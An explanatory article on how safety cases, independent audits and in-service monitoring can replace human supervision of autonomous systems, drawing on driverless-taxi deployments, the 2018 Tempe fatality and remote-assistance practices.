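# Safety cases, third-party audits and monitoring in place of human oversight of autonomous systems

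## What are safety cases, audits and monitoring meant to replace?

Safety cases, third-party audits and monitoring are ways to justify confidence in a machine that runs without a person watching it closely enough to step in. A safety case is a written argument that the system is safe enough. In an audit, outsiders examine that argument and the organisation behind it. Monitoring is continued measurement of the system once it is in use. Engineers call all of this assurance. It is needed for driverless cars and, more recently, for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a file system to pursue a task over many steps.

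On 13 March 2026, Uber began offering rides in Las Vegas in Motional's self-driving cars. A human operator sat in the driver's seat of each car and monitored the road, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). On 2 December, Motional began running the same model of car in the city with that seat empty. Passengers can reach a support worker through the app or a screen in the car, and remote staff can give a car guidance, such as telling it to avoid a road. But the remote staff never drive, Motional's chief executive said in CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. No operator is therefore ready to brake if the car starts to do something dangerous.

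### Approval, supervision and review after the fact

People can control machines more or less closely. In the closest form, a person approves each action before it takes effect, as when software flags a suspect region on a head scan and a radiologist decides on the diagnosis. In a looser form, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, which was the operator's job in Las Vegas from March to December. A person can also review how an organisation has run its system over the past weeks or months, and order changes. Such a review may prevent later accidents but cannot stop one in progress.

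Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count nearly all of this as human oversight. In the real-time layer of their framework, an overseer halts or overrides single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers study behaviour across many tasks and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. Under this broad definition, a car with an empty driver's seat is still under human oversight, because engineers and compliance officers still oversee it. A narrower definition fits the Las Vegas case better. It limits human oversight to supervision by a person who can understand what a system is doing and intervene in time to prevent harm. An autonomous system is then one that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving or closely watching each one. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time supervision, which the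 narrower definition requires, may be infeasible where many AI models or agents interact.

### What the supervisor contributes

The operator's most obvious contribution is to notice that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants action. The cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to pick them out from everything else and interpret them correctly. A safety driver sees many of them through the windscreen, while someone supervising an AI agent may have only a log.

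A supervisor who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the supervisor has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether any available action would address the risk soon enough and without unacceptable downsides. People are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods, so a supervisor may fail to notice a problem or to act on it, but human oversight at least assigns both tasks to someone.

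Human operators also supply judgement in cases that nobody foresaw. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drive from York to London. The goal is only partly defined, and a human driver will "fill in" the details on the way. When engineers build an autonomous car, those decisions pass to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of context. Some autonomous systems hardly face this problem. The Docklands Light Railway in London has long run automated trains, but barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic, so there is less to fill in than on a city street.

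The supervisor is also someone to hold responsible. If a car crashes, others can ask the person who could have braked why it did not stop. Having someone to hold responsible is worth little when that person never had a real chance to act, and Gaube and colleagues warn against oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

Developers propose a different substitute for each of these functions:

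| What the supervisor supplies | What developers put in its place | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of errors | Tests before release, fault monitors in the system, analysis of data from use | Errors that nobody thought to measure |
| Intervention | An automatic move to a safe state, limits on operation, withdrawal of the fleet | Dangers that the system does not recognise, or that stopping does not remove |
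| Judgement in unforeseen cases | Restrictions on where the system operates, advice from remote staff | No general substitute |
| Someone to hold responsible | An organisation that accepts the remaining risk | Whether anyone outside can make it answer |

The replacements for detection and intervention are the most concrete. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), which dates from when operators still sat in the cars, describes safety monitors on components and subsystems. When a monitor detects a fault, the vehicle performs a "minimal risk maneuver", driving itself into a safe state. This works well enough for a failed sensor, but it does less when all the parts work and the car has misunderstood the scene in front of it.

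Judgement has no obvious replacement, but developers reduce the need for it by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is intended to operate. Motional's driverless cars, for example, serve the Strip, downtown and the shopping districts of Las Vegas, but not the airport or the highways. However, McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays within its intended conditions. They add a separate phase to their safety process for when it leaves them, including cases where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

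Remote staff fill part of the gap. Motional's *Smart Choices*, a company article on remote assistance, says the cars handle 99% of routine driving situations, which seems to be a round figure rather than a measurement. The harder cases include construction debris blowing across a road and a vehicle parked illegally across the lanes. A remote worker who advises the car in such a case is still supplying human judgement, only from a distance. The arrangement also depends on the car, or someone watching it, recognising in time that it needs help, and the car will not request help if it is wrongly confident that it can cope.

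### The three methods

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory and still present different hazards, so an argument that holds for one building may fail in the other. Motional's top claim is that its driving system is free of unreasonable risk. The company supports this with narrower claims about how it manages safety, how the vehicle copes with faults and attacks, and whether the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human. Evidence for the driving claim comes from simulation, closed courses and public roads. Safeguards cannot remove all risk, and somebody must explicitly accept the residual risk. At Motional, a Safety Review Board of company leaders does this,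 approves the safety case, and decides whether a software release or a deployment goes ahead.

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the system or the organisation against stated criteria. Without criteria, the auditor can only offer an opinion. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues model their proposal on financial auditing. They want an open process to turn laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that a company either meets or fails. Auditors would look for a risk assessment made before the system enters use, a record from which investigators can reconstruct a failure, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder, and compliance with the rules of each place and industry where the system operates.

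Experts from the technical inspection company TÜV SÜD spent 18 months reviewing one of Motional's earlier systems, according to Motional (2021). They interviewed employees, read designs, analysed test results, and checked training procedures and staff qualifications. They then endorsed operation with an empty driver's seat, although a steward who could stop the car still rode on the passenger side. This account comes from Motional, which had sought the review. Motional again planned assessments by TÜV SÜD for the 2026 service, according to the trade site EVMagz.

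Monitoring covers two activities on different timescales. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system while it operates and can stop or restrict it, so it is the closest substitute for a person ready to brake. In-service monitoring collects and reports safety data after deployment. Staff choose safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, and a reading beyond the threshold shows that some claim in the safety case may be false. In-service monitoring is meant to protect later passengers, because it usually comes too late for the passenger whose trip produced the data.

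### How the methods depend on each other

Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its taxis give way to emergency vehicles. As evidence, it cites perhaps several thousand simulated encounters and a few hundred on a closed course with real sirens. An auditor checks the tests and finds that none included a fire engine coming the wrong way up a one-way street, so the taxis might not give way there. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, meaning one that, if true, undermines a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. The developer can run the missing tests and change the software if the taxis fail, or it can narrow the claim and keep the taxis off one-way streets.

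Once the cars are in service, staff measure how often the cars fail to give way per thousand encounters. If the rate crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt, whatever the auditor concluded. The developer then has to repair the system and revise the case, restrict the service, or take the cars off the road. If it does none of these, whoever gave permission for the service has grounds to withdraw that permission.

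Safety cases, audits and monitoring each lose much of their use if one of the others is missing. Without a safety case, an auditor has to guess what the developer is claiming, and staff who monitor the fleet cannot tell which numbers bear on its safety. Without an audit, the developer judges its own work. Without monitoring, nobody checks the safety case against data from use, so it describes the system as it was on the day of approval, and these systems change often. Motional reviews its case after software and hardware updates, after changes in how or where the cars operate, and after new findings from monitoring or an investigation. By that rule, adding the airport to the Las Vegas service would require another review. The three methods also need somebody with the authority and the will to stop the service when a threshold is crossed.

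### What it means to be accountable

The fourth function in the table, someone to hold responsible, needs a stricter definition than the everyday one. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of a sanction in the definition, even if nobody ever imposes one, because it separates being held to account from merely providing information.

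For a driverless taxi, the actor is most plausibly the company that put it on the road. The car can supply a log of what it did, but a log does not justify the decision to deploy it. The forum might be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee. It would examine the company's own conduct, such as why it accepted a residual risk or how it responded to a warning in the data. The consequences could range from public criticism to a fine or the loss of a permit, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens notes that ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but usually have to leave enforcement to others. An auditor who can only report findings is in much the same position.

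Some practices that look like accountability fall short of this definition. In August 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published the framework behind its safety case, including how its engineers identify hazards and decide whether to release an update. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) presented this as an attempt to build trust in a country with no federal performance standards for such cars, where developers largely decide for themselves when a car is safe enough. Outsiders can question the published framework, but publication does not oblige Zoox to answer them. Bovens holds that transparency alone is insufficient for accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Motional's Safety Review Board can question a project team and refuse a release, so employees answer to it, but its members are the company's own leaders. Whether the company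 answers to anyone else depends largely on the law.

Whether these methods make systems safer is a separate question from whether they make someone answerable. A company could open its logs to a court and pay in full for every crash while its cars kept crashing at the same rate, and another could run a very safe fleet but owe nobody an explanation for a rare death. The two questions also require different evidence. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and applying that standard to its replacements means comparing injuries with and without them. Applying Bovens's definition of accountability means identifying the forum, whether the company must answer its questions, and what can happen if the answers are bad.

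## How reliable are people who supervise automated systems?

Safety cases, audits and monitoring can replace human oversight if they do as well as real supervisors, who often do badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, with examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, and also ask them to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

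### How supervision fails

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people lose effective visual attention after about half an hour when little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log of readings to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply to safety drivers in cars, because a street gives them more to look at than a steady dial. However, the software mistakes they are watching for can be just as rare as faults in a plant.

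People also pay less attention to an automated system as it improves, and the less often it fails, the worse they are at detecting its failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reviewed research on this "automation complacency" in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants.

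Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and the safety driver misses 10 of them. Engineers then cut the mistakes to 10, but the driver, who now almost never has to step in, misses 5. The tenfold improvement in the software has made the supervised car only twice as safe.

Complacent operators fail to check the machine's output, while those with automation bias check it but accept it even when other evidence contradicts it. Bainbridge points out that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the supervisor has no obvious grounds for overruling it, which makes this bias hard to avoid.

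Supervisors also lose the skills they need in an emergency. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who could move a process smoothly to a new level, while novices made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who spends long enough only monitoring may become a novice again, and will then have to take over after something has gone wrong. Supervisors also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but someone who has to intervene at once doesn't have that time.

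Finally, a computer can produce more decisions than anyone can check. Bainbridge argues that a person cannot verify in real time that a fast computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If an AI agent takes ten actions a minute and a reviewer needs a minute to understand each one, the reviewer must either let nine in ten through unread or slow the agent to a tenth of its speed.

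### The death in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 combined several of these problems. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph at night, with an operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed a pedestrian, whom KPBS (2019) named as Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator:

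| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, static object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve, at 3.9 seconds |
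| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Steers left, at 39 mph |

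The software detected Herzberg early, but whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The design then relied on the operator to handle the emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software delayed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just reduce its severity. Her first warning therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

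The NTSB estimated that, even without the warning, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But according to phone records, a television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

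The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. If complacency was responsible, it had built up over those earlier trips rather than during this drive, because the show was already playing when the car reached the public road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, although other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it, and Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division.

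Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was active, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the result too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. After removing the second operator and disabling Volvo's braking, Uber relied mainly on one person to watch the road, and it rarely checked whether she was doing so.

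### Policies that rely on supervision

Governments also rely on supervisors without checking whether they can do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Many of the algorithms the paper discusses inform decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or which families child services should investigate.

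Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies call for. Second, having a person oversee a faulty algorithm makes it look acceptable, so agencies adopt it with a false sense of security. They and their suppliers can then blame frontline staff for the harm it causes. Few of the policies cite research on how people use algorithms, and when those that do discuss the limits of oversight, they usually warn about over-reliance on the algorithm's advice.

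Most of this concerns people who receive a recommendation and then decide, often with time to think, so it is more relevant to people reviewing an AI's drafts or recommendations than to a safety driver waiting for a rare fault. Still, both cases involve the same mistake of counting a person as a safeguard without any evidence that the person can do the task.

Green proposes to move the burden from individual supervisors to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a supervisor would not make it permissible. This is close to a safety case followed by outside review, though Green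 wants democratic approval and not just an expert's verdict. He wants governments to test human oversight before relying on it, not to abandon it and depend on the algorithm alone.

### When supervision works

According to the Tempe records, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging about 19 minutes before the crash, and the same operator took the wheel three seconds later, even though the show was streaming then too. Someone who is bad at watching for a rare event may still respond quickly to an alarm. Bainbridge recommends alarms wherever an operator must notice such an event quickly, but she warns against using too many because a mass of flashing lights confuses people.

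The time an operator has to respond makes a large difference. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, engineers need a reliable automatic response. If they cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they should not build the process. By that standard, Uber should have had the car brake automatically instead of relying on its operator.

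Operators also benefit from practice, either controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or training on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wants training to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. She also wants the failures of automatic systems to be obvious. If a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work at a pace and by methods that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

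Staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert would backfire by teaching them to distrust the system. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the deficiencies, which is a judgement about their design rather than evidence that crashes fell. Uber also improved the software and, according to Fortune, told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

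Accident investigations probably make supervisors look worse than they are, because there is no accident to investigate when a driver brakes in time. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which may well have been the better outcome. These figures leave out every crash that an operator prevented, so they can't be used to calculate how often supervision succeeds.

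### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

Other companies besides Motional employ remote staff to advise their vehicles. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about these workers to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In their replies, the companies described a different job from the one the operator had in Tempe.

Waymo gave the most detailed reply. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, which the company's system assigns to an available agent trained for that type of question. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another car. The software keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and it can reject the advice. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

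Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 40 or so. Nobody could supervise that many cars, and Waymo says its agents do not try to. They answer requests and never watch a car in case something goes wrong. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, but it would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber's software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to ask an agent for help. Waymo says it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions.

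The companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its specialists can only give information or advice. They work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, to move it out of a bad position. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

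Remote staff also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent an agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car resumed driving and passed the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

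*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reasonably uses the Austin incident to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident gives less support to the senator's concern about foreign staff. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, but the agent who gave the wrong answer was in the United States.

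Markey's office also asked about latency, the delay in sending information between car and agent. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with Waymo giving 150 for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Research cited by his office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has set a limit for remote advice, which should tolerate more delay because the software still controls the car. Latency matters most where staff can drive the car remotely, and Tesla did not provide a figure.

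None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars receive help from remote staff. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility said they were not comparable between companies and could mislead. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much these fleets still depend on human judgement, or whether that dependence is shrinking, as Waymo says it is for its own fleet. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, and announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff and require companies to report how they use them.

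## How is a safety case for an autonomous system built and challenged?

A company that takes the operator out of its cars has to show in some other way that the cars are safe enough, and test results alone rarely do this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failing is only about 50%. The most dangerous failures of an airliner's systems have to be rarer than one in a billion hours, which would take 100,000 years or more to test. But someone who is already 95% confident that the system contains no serious fault can expect about ten more failure-free hours for each one observed. A safety case sets out the reasons for this prior confidence so that other people can check them.

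Suppose a company wants to run 100 driverless taxis in one city. The top claim in its safety case is that the taxis cause no more than 2 injury crashes per million miles. These figures are illustrative, but safety engineers build and challenge real cases in the same way.

### Defining the system and the acceptable risk

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the University of York's method for building such a case. The method has eight stages, and engineers go back to earlier ones as they learn more. They begin by defining what the system does by itself, because people may still do part of the job. An office delivery robot, for example, may rely on staff to load its parcels. The taxis do all the driving, but depot workers clean their sensors.

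Engineers then describe the operational design domain. The description needs enough detail to reveal hazards, but too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose laser sensor cannot detect glass. If the description mentions walls but not their material, nobody will notice the problem. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, they recommend listing children and adults separately. The taxi company includes streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, by day and night, in dry weather and rain, but excludes snow. It lists parked vehicles by height, because a van can hide an adult while a small car hides only a child.

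The company also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. SACE takes this decision as an input and does not explain how to make it. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from an ordinary one, so a direct comparison with human drivers may not be enough to determine what risk is acceptable.

A limit of 2 injury crashes per million miles leaves open which crashes count and who gets hurt. Counting only crashes that the taxis "cause" might exclude one in which another driver ran into a taxi. The company avoids arguments about fault by counting every crash that involves a taxi and injures someone. The fleet could still stay within its limit if most of the injured were children near the same two schools, which is a reason to set separate limits for some places or groups.

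### From hazards to evidence

Under SACE, engineers describe a hazardous scenario by combining what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. For example, a taxi is passing a parked van, a child is about to step out from behind the van, and the taxi keeps its speed. This scenario is hazardous even though nothing in the taxi has broken. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the car industry has one standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another, ISO 21448, for equipment that works correctly but is not good enough for the situation.

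In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica in almost exactly this scenario. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened a preliminary evaluation. If Waymo's figures are right, the car braked hard but still hit the child, so a safety case has to cover how fast a car is going before anyone appears.

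A car's stopping distance is *vt + v²/2a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. If a taxi reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, it needs 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph but only 6.6 metres from 15 mph. The company therefore adds a rule that taxis slow to 15 mph beside any parked vehicle that could hide a person. SACE calls the full set of these rules and limits the safe operating concept.

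The company next divides its allowance of 2 injury crashes per million miles. Collisions with other vehicles get 1.2, cyclists 0.3, pedestrians 0.3 and everything else 0.2, including passengers hurt when a taxi brakes hard. Of the 0.3 for pedestrians, the company gives 0.1 to people who step out from behind parked vehicles. Three subclaims support that figure:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
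|---|---|---|
| People step out from behind a parked vehicle less than 15 metres ahead of a taxi no more than 5 times per million miles | 8 such events in recordings of 3 million miles on the same streets, with an operator in the car | People behave the same way when the driver's seat is empty |
| Taxis slow to 15 mph beside any parked vehicle that could hide a person | Speed logs from the same drives | The sensors are clean and correctly aligned |
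| Taxis that have slowed injure no more than 1 in 50 of the people who step out | 400 runs on a closed course, with the taxi touching a dummy in 3 | The dummy steps out at the same distances as people in the recordings |

Five events per million miles, with an injury in at most 1 of 50, gives the required 0.1.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate what evidence measures from what it is useful for. The company measured how often a taxi touched a dummy, but it needs to know how often taxis will injure people. To infer the second rate from the first, it has to justify treating the dummy like a person and the course like a street.

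This step is easy to get wrong. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines instead, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

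### Two notations

A full safety case can contain thousands of pieces of evidence and steps of reasoning, so engineers usually draw the argument as a tree with the top claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. They mostly use one of two notations, claims-argument-evidence and goal structuring notation, which have different names for similar parts:

| Part of the taxi case | Claims-argument-evidence | Goal structuring notation |
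|---|---|---|
| "Taxis slow to 15 mph beside parked vehicles" | Claim | Goal |
| Dividing injury crashes by what the taxi hits | Argument | Strategy |
| Report on the 400 runs | Evidence | Solution |
| "The categories cover every injury crash" | Side-claim | Justification or assumption |
| Streets, weather and speeds of the service | Definition that makes the claim precise | Context |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for a British defence laboratory. They use claims-argument-evidence with five standard building blocks. *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, for example turning "safe enough" into 2 injury crashes per million miles. *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, as the company did with types of crash. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as using a dummy in place of a person. *Calculation*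 derives a value from other values, and *evidence incorporation* attaches a test report or other evidence to the claim it supports. A side-claim explains why a step is valid.

York uses goal structuring notation in SACE. Black squares in the diagrams mark points where a reader needs a separate argument for confidence, for instance that the engineers have found all the hazards.

The drawings can look more exact than they are. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the meaning of goal structuring notation is still largely informal. Experts have to judge, for example, whether a goal needs all the goals beneath it or only one of them. The taxi company's main claim depends on all three of its subclaims, but a reader who thought good braking was enough might not worry if the taxis sometimes failed to slow down.

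### Three attacks on the pedestrian claim

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a taxi had injured several people who stepped out, that record would rebut the claim. The three doubts below only undercut it.

**The dummy was as tall as an adult.** Its head showed above some of the parked cars before it stepped out, so the software could detect it earlier than it could detect a child. The company accepts this criticism and repeats the runs with a child-sized dummy. The taxis now take 0.8 seconds to react and need 8.6 metres to stop. Engineers retrain the software with more pictures of partly hidden children, and the reaction time falls back to 0.5 seconds. They then have to repeat the adult runs, because retraining may have changed how the software responds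 to adults.

**All the test runs took place on a dry road.** The taxis also operate in rain, when they can brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 9 metres to stop from 15 mph. The company could withdraw them whenever it rains, but instead it lowers the limit beside parked vehicles to 12 mph on wet roads, which shortens the stopping distance to 6.3 metres, and runs new tests on a wet course. It must then also show that the taxis can tell when a road is wet.

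One doubt about the taxis is that they may rely on a map to know where vehicles park, and so would not slow down for a double-parked van. The company rejects this because the speed rule uses only what the sensors detect. When engineers deleted all parking information from the map, the taxis still slowed for a double-parked van in each of 100 runs.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that a developer also record why it dismissed a doubt and what it assumed, so that reviewers can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change. Here the company assumed that the speed rule does not use the map. If a later software version does use it, the 100 runs no longer justify dismissing the doubt.

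Someone had to think of these three doubts about dummies, rain and maps. Gohar and Hunter (2025) write in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that the search for defeaters is generally unstructured. To make it more systematic, they sorted real examples into seven broad categories. A long list of defeaters doesn't prove that the search was thorough, because a developer could fill many pages with doubts that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* warns of superficial, "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

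### What autonomy and machine learning change

Engineers can specify fairly completely what a conventional controller has to do, but they cannot do this for a car in a city. Hawkins and colleagues say that the set of scenarios that may occur on an urban street is too large to specify exhaustively. Some scenarios within the operational design domain will go unidentified, and the system will have no specific protection against them.

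SACE therefore requires evidence that the list of scenarios is sufficiently complete. Experienced people from different fields review the list, perhaps with the help of simulations, and engineers compare it with what autonomous systems have encountered in the field. If the taxi company keeps finding situations in its recordings that are not on its list, such as a courier climbing out of a van's side door into the road, the list is still too short. The company can be more confident once it stops finding new situations, but rare ones may still be missing, so Hawkins and colleagues also want systems that can adapt safely to events nobody anticipated.

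Machine learning changes what counts as evidence. In conventional software, a reviewer can often trace a requirement to the code that carries it out. A taxi's pedestrian detector has learned from examples, and no line of its code describes what a half-hidden child looks like. The company therefore has to argue partly from the training data, showing that the data include enough partly hidden children, at night and in rain, and that people labelled them correctly. Even a million pictures of adults in plain view would add little support for the claim about parked vehicles.

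Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues base their argument for a machine-learning sensor on real and simulated trials and on how developers built the sensor, including whether their data were adequate. Each kind of evidence can make up for some weaknesses in the other. Trials can show that the sensor works in the conditions tested, while the data give some indication of where it might fail in other conditions. SACE does not cover the development of individual components, but York has separate guidance, AMLAS, for components that use machine learning.

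The system may also leave the conditions it was designed for. SACE divides the top of the argument into one claim about operation inside the defined conditions and another about operation outside them. For the second claim, the taxi company must show that a taxi recognises when snow has begun to fall, can finish switching to a different way of driving, and then acts with as little risk as possible. The least risky action depends on where the taxi is, since stopping at once may be right on a quiet street but dangerous just after a bend.

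The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, first published in 2020. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe how to apply it to driverless vehicles. They work for Edge Case Research, which helps developers of autonomous vehicles and assesses safety, so they have a commercial interest in its use. UL 4600 gives engineers prompts of the form "Have you considered this?" and leaves them to make the argument, rather than prescribing a particular design or test. This suits new technology, for which there may be no accepted test, but it relies more on the judgment of whoever assesses the answers.

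SACE covers only the work before deployment, while UL 4600 also covers the period afterwards. Developers attach safety performance indicators to individual claims. If the taxi company claimed that no more than 5 people per million miles would step out close to its taxis, but counts 9, it knows that part of its case is wrong even if nobody has been hurt. Developers also have to work out how each change to the system affects the case.

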